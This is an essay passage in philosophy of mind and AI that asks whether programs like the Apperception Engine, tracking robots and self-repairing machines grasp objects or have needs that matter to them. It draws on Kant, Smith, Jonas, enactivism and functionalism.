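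A theory must also satisfy four unity conditions, which Richard Evans derives from Kant:

- *Spatial unity*: at every step, a chain of relations connects each object to every other. The relations needn't be spatial.
- *Conceptual unity*: every property or relation belongs to some constraint, such as that a sensor is either on or off and never both.
- *Static unity*: everything true at one step satisfies all the constraints and all the rules about what holds at a single step.
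- *Temporal unity*: causal rules connect each step to the next, and they apply to all objects at all times.

The rules can't mention any object by name, so the program can't explain *a*'s behaviour with a rule that applies only to *a* and must look for general laws.

### How well it did

Richard Evans and colleagues tested the program on five kinds of problem, with a limit of 4 hours each on an ordinary desktop computer. They counted an answer as correct only if the program got every missing value right.

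| Task | Problems | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Predict a row of 11 cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule | 256 | 97.3% |
| Continue drum rhythms and nursery tunes | 30 | 73.3% |
| Continue letter sequences from intelligence tests | 30 | 76.7% |
| Combine readings from light and touch sensors | 20 | 85% |
| Say where moving objects are while others hide them | 20 | 90% |

In the first task, the program inferred an arrangement of the cells without any information about which ones were next to each other. It did far better than the neural networks the researchers compared it with, but those networks were small and had to learn from a single short sequence. V-JEPA's 2025 results on hidden objects show that this comparison is out of date.

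The researchers also removed parts of the program to see which mattered. Without conceptual unity, accuracy fell to 5.3 per cent on the cells, 0 on the music and 6.7 per cent on the letters. If "on" doesn't exclude "off", new facts never replace old ones, and the program soon represents every sensor as both on and off. Without spatial unity, accuracy was 95.7, 73.3 and 73.3 per cent, so the condition that most resembles our idea of a single world with things in it contributed little to these scores.

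The original program also failed badly if even one reading was wrong, because its explanation had to cover the mistake too. A version that could treat readings as errors averaged 88 per cent on ten simple sequences when 30 per cent of the readings were wrong. However, it needed sequences about three times as long to find the pattern in clean data. In *Making Sense of Raw Input* (2021), Richard Evans and another group connected the program to a neural network so that it could start from raw images instead of ready-made symbols. His 2022 chapter presents this combination as a way of joining perception to conceptual thought.

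### Whether positing an object is understanding one

When the program adds sensor *c*, it represents something for which it has no readings, gives it a state at every step, and uses it to explain what the other sensors do. This looks more like a thought about an unseen thing than anything in the tracking robot does. But several features of the concept of an object were built into the program before it received any readings.

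The program never has to re-identify a sensor, because each reading arrives labelled as a reading of *a* or of *b*. The hidden-object task also appears to make re-identification unnecessary, because its input consists of the positions of the moving objects whenever they are visible. The tracking robot has to work out for itself which readings belong to the same object.

The conditions on a theory also ensure that objects continue to exist when they are not perceived. Richard Evans and colleagues prove that if an object from the readings appears at any step of a successful theory, it appears at every step. The program could therefore represent a bubble's bursting as a change in the bubble's state, but not as the bubble ceasing to exist.

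The theory with hidden cells comes closest to what Gareth Evans wanted. The cells keep their colours whether or not a sensor is in them, and what a sensor registers depends on what is there and where the sensor is. That is a simple theory of perception. However, it has the highest complexity score of the three theories, so the program would reject it. In the reported run, the program first found a theory with hidden states and later one with a hidden sensor. Counting the facts and rules the researchers print, both theories score 15, so the preference for simplicity did not favour the theory that includes the hidden sensor as an object.

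Unity alone isn't a sign of understanding either. The researchers show that every series of readings has some theory that satisfies all four conditions. For a sensor that alternates between on and off over seven steps, one can invent a separate hidden state for each step and place the sensor inside an extra object that represents the world. They call such a theory "unilluminating" because it captures no pattern.

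A Kantian could fairly answer that the concept of an object is supposed to be built in, because nobody could learn it from experience that wasn't already organised into objects. On this view, we should judge a system by what it can do with the concept, not by how it got it. The program can apply general laws to things it has never detected and recombine objects and properties freely. But it can't act, so it can't go and look for *c*. Brian Cantwell Smith thinks a grasp of objects also requires that being wrong matters to the system, and nothing in the program's situation makes a wrong theory matter to it. We could reasonably say that the program has part of the concept, because it has the logical form of thoughts about objects but lacks most of the abilities that connect those thoughts to particular things.

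### Baiasu's objection

The philosopher Sorin Baiasu (2022), in *The Challenge of (Self-)Consciousness*, argues that such a program isn't a cognitive agent, however well it performs. He is responding to a 2017 claim by Richard Evans, which Baiasu notes Evans doesn't repeat in his 2022 chapter.

1. A cognitive agent counts its own sensory states as representing the world.
2. It can do this only if it could become conscious of those states as its own.
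3. The program constructs rules and obeys constraints on them, but nothing in it plays the part of this self-consciousness.
4. So the program isn't a cognitive agent.

The first step relies on a contrast between people and instruments. When the mercury rises in an aquarium thermometer, a person counts the rise as a change in the water's temperature, but the thermometer doesn't count it as anything. The second step comes from Kant, who held that "I think" must be able to accompany all my representations. This requirement doesn't demand constant reflection. Someone absorbed in her work isn't thinking about herself, but she can tell us what she is doing if we ask.

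To support the third step, Baiasu describes a thermostat that keeps a liquid from boiling. One rule turns on a cooler when the temperature approaches the boiling point. A second rule adjusts the first according to air pressure, since liquids boil at lower temperatures when the pressure is lower. For water, the second rule would lower the limit from 100 degrees at sea level to about 90 degrees at 70 per cent of sea-level pressure. This device has a rule and a constraint on the rule, yet it plainly isn't a cognitive agent. Baiasu thinks the program has a similar structure, apart from its complexity.

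An engineer chose both of the thermostat's rules, whereas the program constructs its rules from the readings and would construct different rules from different readings. This difference is important because it means the program isn't just a more complex thermostat. It answers the comparison, but it doesn't show that the program can think of its states as its own, since a system could construct its own rules and still lack that ability.

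A better reply is that this ability could be added. Dieter Schönecker, who edited *Kant and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) with Hyeongjoo Kim, suggested to Baiasu that a computer's control unit might unify its states without any "I". Baiasu answered that a calculator can produce 4 from 2 and 2 without taking the 4 to be the result of adding. This is true of a calculator, which makes no further use of the steps. But a program could record which readings came from its own sensors, where the sensors were, and which readings it had overruled on the basis of its theory, then use that record to decide which of its conclusions to give up. It would be treating its states as its own fallible evidence about the world, which is much of what step 2 requires. Baiasu allows that an extended version of the program might do some of this.

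If he insists that the program would still not be *conscious* of its states, his objection depends on whether the program has felt experience, which we don't seem able to settle from any list of rules and records. The objection would also no longer be specifically about the concept of an object.

The program and the thermostat raise opposite problems for the middle position. The program has part of the understanding that, on the middle position, a system can do without. But in the example there is nothing for it to be aware of, because the researchers wrote the readings themselves and no third sensor ever existed.

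## What makes a state meaningful to the system itself

Suppose someone sets a thermostat to 20 degrees, but the boiler breaks down on a winter night and the room falls to 5 degrees by morning. The people in the house are cold and their pipes may freeze, but the thermostat is no worse off. Its coil bends as well at 5 degrees as at 20. The set point is the owner's preference, and if the owner had turned the dial down to 5 before going on holiday, the same room would have been at the right temperature.

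The possibility of damage wouldn't obviously make a thermostat's states meaningful to it. Frost might crack its case, but frost also cracks paving stones, and hardly anyone thinks this is bad for the stone. Suppose the thermostat runs on a battery that fails below freezing. It then has to keep the room warm to keep working, which looks more like an animal keeping itself warm. But if the battery fails, the thermostat is still intact and will work again once the room warms up, so it isn't clear that anything has gone wrong for it.

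### Smith on taking something to be an object

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, asked what must be true of a system for it to "register" an object as an object. He used "register" in a richer sense than usual, to mean finding the world intelligible.

Brian Cantwell Smith thought that creatures divide the world into objects because their projects require it, not because the world comes already divided. The London Review of Books' *Insanely Complicated, Hopelessly Inadequate* describes an example from his book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which compares a map of the islands in Georgian Bay, Ontario, with an aerial photograph. On the map, each island has a clear edge. The photograph also shows the rock under the water, which makes it much harder to say where one island ends or how many there are. A person mooring a boat and a person drawing up property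 deeds might reasonably count them differently. Smith thought early AI researchers went wrong by giving their programs objects that were already defined.

He called a related mistake an inscription error. As Toribio (1999) explains in *Extruding Intentionality from the Metaphysical Flux*, a theorist makes this error when they build assumptions about what exists into a system and then read them off the system as if they were a discovery. Her example is AM, a mathematics program that owed much of its success to the mathematical knowledge already implicit in its programmer's notation. It would be the same error to treat the tracking robot's records as evidence that the robot has found out that the world contains things, because its programmer gave it one record per thing.

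A system that takes something to be an object must also be able to distinguish it from whatever fits its description. Keer (2022), in *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again*, quotes Smith's example of a computer that copies a file to the USB stick in slot A. If a trickster swaps the stick just before the copying starts, the computer writes the file to the trickster's stick, because it can't distinguish a particular stick from "what is in the drive". An engineer could make it check a serial number, but then a stick with a forged number would pass. A forgery might fool a person too, but she understands what it would mean for the stick to be the wrong one, even when she can't tell that it is. Smith thought representation exists so that a system can behave appropriately towards things beyond its immediate causal reach, and that this depends on a large network of social practices.

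Smith's further conditions resemble those that other philosophers set for having the concept of an object. The system must distinguish how things appear from how they are, and what is actual from what is merely possible. When its representation does not match the object, it must *defer* to the object, which means treating the representation as what has to change. It must also take itself to be a knower.

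### Why the difference has to matter

Smith's most distinctive condition is that the system must care. Melanie Mitchell, in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, quotes him as saying there must be right and wrong for the system, and "that difference must matter, to it". He complained that computers don't give a damn, a phrase that Schrier, in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith*, says Smith took from the philosopher John Haugeland.

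1. To take something to be an object is to treat one's own representation as answerable to it.
2. A system does this only if it counts a mismatch as its own mistake and gives way to the object.
3. A system to which nothing matters can't count anything as a mistake. It changes its records only because someone built it to.
4. So nothing is an object for such a system.

The argument depends mostly on step 3. The tracking robot changes its record when the ball isn't where the record puts it, so it defers to the ball in its behaviour. A critic can say that this is all deferring is, and that people also got their tendency to correct mistakes from evolution and upbringing. Smith's best answer is that the robot loses nothing if it leaves the record wrong. According to Schrier, Smith thought that all living creatures have some commitment to the world, however simple their calculations, because an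 animal with a badly wrong picture of its surroundings may die. He didn't think being artificial was itself an obstacle.

This explains why accuracy matters to an animal, but it doesn't show that accuracy has to matter to the animal for it to take something to be an object. A severely depressed woman may stop caring whether she is right about anything and still know that the chair in front of her will be there after she leaves. Smith could reply that she learned what it is to be wrong when she still cared about it. But then caring would be necessary only to acquire the ability to take things to be objects.

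Smith called what computers do *reckoning*. They manipulate representations that we can interpret as about the world, without holding those representations accountable to it. He used *judgment* for fair-minded thought that suits the situation and rests on ethical commitment. Suppose a hospital program recommends ten times the usual dose of a drug because someone misplaced a decimal point in the patient's weight. It has reckoned correctly from the number it received. A nurse with judgment would stop, because she knows the number is supposed to describe the man in the bed. A programmer could add a rule that rejects unusual doses, but Smith would call this more reckoning.

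*The Human and the Mechanical* (2024) applies Smith's conditions to ChatGPT and concludes that it can't judge what is true because it lacks the notion of truth. Smith wrote in 2019 that no approach to AI had even begun to address judgment, and Mitchell thinks this is still true. Because Smith accepted that reckoning could be astonishingly powerful, better test results can't refute his view, but this also leaves it unclear what would show that a machine had begun to judge. Keer, similarly, often couldn't tell whether Smith was describing a specific mechanism or sketching what a future theory should explain.

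Toribio makes a deeper objection to Smith's earlier book, *On the Origin of Objects* (1996). Smith wanted to explain how subjects and objects become distinct without assuming either at the start, and she argues that he doesn't succeed. His later conditions seem to have the same problem. If only a knower can take things to be objects, and a knower must already take itself to be one, we still don't know how a system could begin to do either.

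### Heidegger's lizard

Animals might be a good place to start, because things seem to matter to them before they can think about them. In lectures of 1929–30, the German philosopher Martin Heidegger compared a stone, a lizard and a human being. A stone lying on a path presses on the ground, but the ground isn't there *for* the stone. If we throw the stone into a ditch, it stays there. A lizard seeks out the rock it basks on, and if we move the lizard away, it goes looking for the rock again. Heidegger thought the rock is there for the lizard in some way, but not *as a rock*, so he suggested crossing out the word "rock" when we say what the lizard is lying on. In his terms, the stone is worldless, the animal is poor in world, and the human being forms a world.

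His examples set a very high standard. The lizard can't ask about the rock's minerals or the sun's astrophysics, but neither can a small child who knows that the rock is a thing she can sit on and come back to. His claim that the lizard has a relation to the rock that the stone lacks is more plausible. As with the bees that moved into a substitute log, though, the lizard's search doesn't show whether it wants that particular rock or any warm place.

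Many desert lizards, while active, keep their bodies between about 35 and 40 degrees by moving between sun and shade. This is a feedback loop with a set point, like a thermostat's, but nobody chose the lizard's set point. A cold lizard is slow to run from a hawk and can't digest its food properly, and one that gets a few degrees too hot dies.

### Jonas on feedback and need

In 1943, Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow, whose work helped to found cybernetics, argued that feedback was enough for purpose. In their view, a torpedo behaves purposefully if it steers towards its target by continually correcting its error. The philosopher Hans Jonas rejected this in an essay he later included in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). He distinguished *having* a purpose from *serving* one. The torpedo serves the purpose of whoever fired it. Feedback explains how a machine reaches a state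 and stays in it, but a thermostat will hold a room at 5 degrees as readily as at 20. Jonas argued that an animal's sensing leads to movement because the animal needs something, such as food.

Jonas traced need to metabolism. An engine burns petrol but consists of the same parts whether or not it is running, whereas an animal's food becomes part of its body. The animal's cells continually break down and replace their own materials, so its body lasts only as long as this activity continues. The thermostat with the frost-prone battery fails Jonas's test because its activity keeps it running but doesn't keep it in existence.

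The contrast between animals and machines isn't quite as sharp as Jonas made it. Some tardigrades, animals usually less than a millimetre long, can dry out until their metabolism is undetectable, then revive in water years later. A dried tardigrade has stopped without ceasing to exist. A reasonable reply is that it survives because of a structure its metabolism built earlier, and that it has to repair itself when it revives. But the difference between animals and machines is then that animals build and repair themselves, rather than that they can never stop.

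### The bacterium and the sugar

Enactivists, who explain minds by the way living things act in their surroundings, developed this idea. The biologist Francisco Varela and his teacher Humberto Maturana had defined living things as *autopoietic*, or self-producing. A cell, for example, is a network of chemical processes that makes its own components, including the membrane that holds the network together. Varela and the philosopher Evan Thompson argued that such a system gives its surroundings a significance they don't have on their own. A sugar molecule has the same structure everywhere, but it is food only for something that must take it in to survive. They used the term *sense-making* for the way a creature deals with things according to what they mean for its survival.

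Petrol is likewise fuel only in relation to engines, so such a relation isn't enough for meaning. Like Jonas's claim, the enactivists' claim depends on the bacterium producing itself.

The bacterium *E. coli* finds sugar by repeatedly swimming straight for about a second, then tumbling to face a random new direction. Its receptors compare the current sugar concentration with that of a few seconds earlier, and if the concentration is rising, the bacterium delays its next tumble. Suppose it swims at 20 micrometres a second, for 2 seconds when heading towards the sugar and 1 second when heading away. One run in each direction takes it 40 micrometres forward and 20 back, so it gets 20 micrometres closer every 3 seconds, although it never chooses a direction.

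In 2005, Ezequiel Di Paolo pointed out that self-production distinguishes life from death but not better from worse, because a self-producing network either continues or falls apart. A cell that merely withstood a shortage of sugar wouldn't be making sense of anything. Di Paolo therefore added *adaptivity* to the theory, which requires a system to distinguish changes that bring it closer to the limits of its survival from changes that take it further away, and to counteract those that bring it closer.

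Bacterial swimming doesn't always meet this condition. The biochemist Julius Adler showed in 1969 that *E. coli* is attracted to some chemicals that it can't use as food, and that mutants unable to digest the sugar galactose still swim towards it. Their receptors respond to the chemical rather than to its effect on the cell, so the mutants' swimming is no more sensitive to their own welfare than the thermostat's contact is to its own. Other bacteria do adjust their swimming to their own energy supply, and in 2010 Matthew Egbert, Xabier Barandiaran and Di Paolo modelled how this might work. Sugar is good for an ordinary bacterium in either case, but the idea of sense-making helps to explain where the cell goes only if the cell's own state affects its steering.

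### Tortoises that went home to recharge

In the late 1940s, the neurophysiologist William Grey Walter built two small wheeled robots, Elmer and Elsie, which he called tortoises. Each had a light sensor, a touch contact and two electronic valves in place of nerve cells. A tortoise wandered in the dark, approached moderate light and turned away from bright light. Its hutch contained a charger and a bright lamp, so a tortoise with a full battery stayed out. As the battery ran down, the circuits amplified the signal from the light sensor less, until the lamp no longer repelled the tortoise. It drove into the hutch and recharged, and then the lamp repelled it again and it left.

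Nothing in the tortoise measured its battery. The loss of power changed its behaviour directly, so its steering depended on its own condition in a way the galactose mutant's doesn't. It could also make mistakes that harmed it. If someone had put an equally bright lamp in an empty corner, a tortoise with a low battery could have driven there and run flat.

People find it hard not to call such a machine hungry. Leach's *Machine Sensation* (2020) discusses the tortoises among other machines that people describe in human terms, and argues that we should speculate about what such machines experience, however different from us they are. She also gives a reason to distrust our first impressions. In an experiment by Clifford Nass and colleagues, people who had used a computer judged its performance less harshly when they used that computer to give their opinion than when they used another one. It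 took very little to make them treat the computer as though it had feelings to hurt.

A modern cleaning robot measures its battery charge. Suppose it uses 1 per cent of its charge for every 5 metres it travels, its dock is 30 metres away, and its program sends it home when the charge falls to 20 per cent. The 20 per cent is another set point. The owner could lower it to 10 without harm, but if the owner lowered it to 3, the robot would stop 15 metres short of the dock. The robot needs 6 per cent to get back, and that limit depends on the battery, the motors and the distance, not on anyone's preference. A robot that tracked the margin between its charge and this limit, and turned round when the margin got too small, would satisfy much of Di Paolo's definition of adaptivity. But it would only be avoiding a stop. A robot with a flat battery is no closer to falling apart than one with a full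 battery, and somebody can carry it to the dock later.

### Robots with something to lose

The neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed in 2019 that engineers make robots more vulnerable. Designers usually protect robots with rigid, durable bodies. Man and Damasio suggested using soft materials that can tear, with sensors throughout, so that a robot would have to keep its body within safe limits and would treat what it sensed as good or bad for that body. Damasio holds that feelings are how a living body's regulation appears in its mind, and he and Man hoped that such robots might have something equivalent to feelings.

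With Hartmut Neven, they tested part of the idea in a 2022 program. A neural network learned to recognise handwritten digits, and the digits it dealt with could raise or lower the rate at which its artificial neurons learned. Recognising digits correctly therefore helped the network preserve its ability to learn. It coped better than an ordinary network when the experimenters kept changing which label went with which picture, and its advantage was greatest when the changes came fastest. This comes closer to a need than the cleaning robot's 20 per cent does, because the network regulates part of its own working. But the experimenters decided which digits would raise or lower the learning rate, and they could restore a damaged network from a saved copy.

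Engineers have also built machines that can repair or add to their own bodies. In 2025, a group led by Eric Markvicka at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln presented an artificial muscle with droplets of liquid metal in its skin. A puncture connects the droplets into a new electrical path. The controller detects this path and sends more current through it, and the heat melts the surrounding plastic until the hole closes. The same year, Philippe Wyder, Hod Lipson and colleagues, working at Columbia University, described robots made of magnetic bars that can attach more bars to themselves, and called this "robot metabolism". In one demonstration, a pyramid-shaped robot added a bar, used it like a walking stick and moved downhill faster. Neither machine makes its own motors or batteries, and the bars last whether or not the robot finds any more. Each machine has one part of what Jonas described,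 repair in the muscle and growth in the robot, but neither has to do this continually to exist.

### Whether anything can fill the role of a need

A functionalist, who holds that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, can argue that a system can have needs whatever it is made of. On this view, a system needs something if it can't continue without it, looks for more when it runs short, puts this search ahead of its other activities, and can learn where to find more. Hunger plays this role in a dog, and if a low battery plays the same role in a robot, the robot has a need too.

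Wandschneider (2022), in *Hegel's phenomenology of the 'animalic soul' and the dementia of sense*, presents the argument for this reply before rejecting it. Like Dennett, he compares a designer's programming with natural selection, and he adds that an animal's nervous system also carries out stored instructions. So he concedes that neither having a designer nor running a program distinguishes machines from animals. Following the philosopher Georg Hegel, he argues that the difference is that only a living thing feels a lack. When a self-driving car finds no parking space, it starts a search routine, but as a car it lacks nothing. A hungry animal lacks something that belongs to its own nature, because it can't remain an animal without food.

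The parking space is too easy an example, since a car can do without one. A car with an almost empty battery is more like a hungry dog, and a functionalist could also describe the dog's search for food as a routine that starts when its stores run low. If Wandschneider means that the dog *feels* the shortage, he has assumed what the functionalist wants him to explain. If he means that food becomes part of the dog's body, he has restated Jonas's argument, which a functionalist can take into account. An artificial system that made all its own parts from raw materials, and broke down whenever it stopped making them, would fill the role Jonas described, whatever the parts were made of.

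Toribio takes a comparison from Haugeland that shows how far functionalists and enactivists agree. A piece of wood is a queen in chess only because of its role in the game, so examining the wood cannot reveal what makes it a queen. Need may be similar, in that whether a falling quantity counts as a need depends on the larger system. Functionalists and enactivists disagree about whether that system has to produce itself or only has to keep operating.

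In *What Enables a Machine to Understand?*, Sloman argues that suitably programmed computers can understand the symbols they use, and treats disputes about whether they *really* understand as disputes about definitions. Someone could say the same about whether a robot really needs its charge. But Sloman adds that an ethical question remains. If we define "need" so that the cleaning robot has one, we will still want to know whether anyone wrongs the robot by leaving it under the sofa with a flat battery, and the definition gives us no reason to think so.

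### Mattering without objects, and objects without mattering

Sugar is good for a bacterium, but the bacterium's receptors respond to the concentration of sugar, regardless of which individual molecules are present. In Strawson's terms, the bacterium registers a feature rather than particular things. If self-production is enough to make a state matter to a system, then some states matter to the bacterium even though it has no grasp of objects.

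The tracking robot can mistake one ball for another, which is part of what the bacterium lacks. But the mistake doesn't harm the robot, and Smith would say that this is why the robot doesn't really take the ball to be an object. It seems simpler to say that the robot has an ability that is useful to someone else.

The kind of need that enactivists start from gives a creature no reason to keep track of particular things for their own sake. Suppose the robot's charger is inside a ball. If somebody replaces that ball with an identical-looking one that has no charger, the robot will go to the wrong ball and run out of power, so the ball's identity affects what happens to the robot. But the robot doesn't need that particular ball, because any ball with a charger would do. Similarly, any food or water that satisfies a creature's hunger or thirst is as good as any other.

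Animals do care about particulars in other cases. A ewe learns the smell of her newborn lamb within a few hours and drives other lambs away. Shepherds sometimes get her to adopt an orphan by dressing it in her dead lamb's skin. Like the tracking robot, she then applies an old record to a new individual. Which lamb it is clearly matters to the ewe in some way, but self-maintenance doesn't explain why. Feeding the wrong lamb takes no more milk than feeding her own, and feeding neither would be better for her own survival. Enactivists would have to extend their account from keeping oneself alive to the other things animals strive for, and natural selection explains those more easily than metabolism does.

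### Whether mattering or objecthood has to be felt

Something can go badly for a living thing that feels nothing at the time. A drop in oxygen is bad for a patient under general anaesthetic, and a drought is in some sense bad for a tree. Wandschneider accepts this for simple life. He counts even a single cell and a meadow flower as subjects because they preserve themselves, but he attributes a mental life only to animals with felt perception. Jonas thought that even the simplest organisms have some trace of inwardness, though the two views do not differ about a bacterium's chemistry.

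Someone who thinks mattering requires feeling can explain these cases differently. The drop in oxygen is bad for the patient because she would otherwise wake up and go on with her life, and the tree has no such life to lose. On this view, "bad for the tree" is like "bad for the car", and a drought matters only to whoever wanted the tree. Smith's word "care" suggests a similar view, since it sounds odd to say that a tree cares about rain.

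Wandschneider also argues that higher animals need feeling to act on what they sense. He says a measurement of glucose couldn't guide their eating directly, because they act on a perceived scene and not by automatic reflex. The measurement first has to become a felt quality, such as the taste of sweetness. This is hard to accept as a general rule, because the patient T.N. walked round obstacles without being aware of them. Mechanisms other than feeling can evidently guide movement, though feeling may still be how hunger works in dogs, as Seth's account of bodily regulation would suggest.

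Feeling without caring may also be possible. Some people with damage to certain parts of the brain say they feel pain but aren't bothered by it, and they make little effort to avoid it. Neurologists call this condition pain asymbolia. Researchers disagree about whether these patients feel pain in the full sense. If they do, even a robot that felt something when a chair hit it might not mind.

The case for feeling is weaker for objecthood. A program can keep a record of a hidden ball, correct it and allow for the camera's position by calculation. None of Smith's other conditions mentions feeling, although he required the system to take itself to be a knower. Baiasu's objection to the Apperception Engine also depended on whether a system could do that without being conscious. A robot with a felt record of the ball could search in the same places and make the same mistakes as one with an unfelt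 record, so we couldn't tell which kind a robot had by watching it search.
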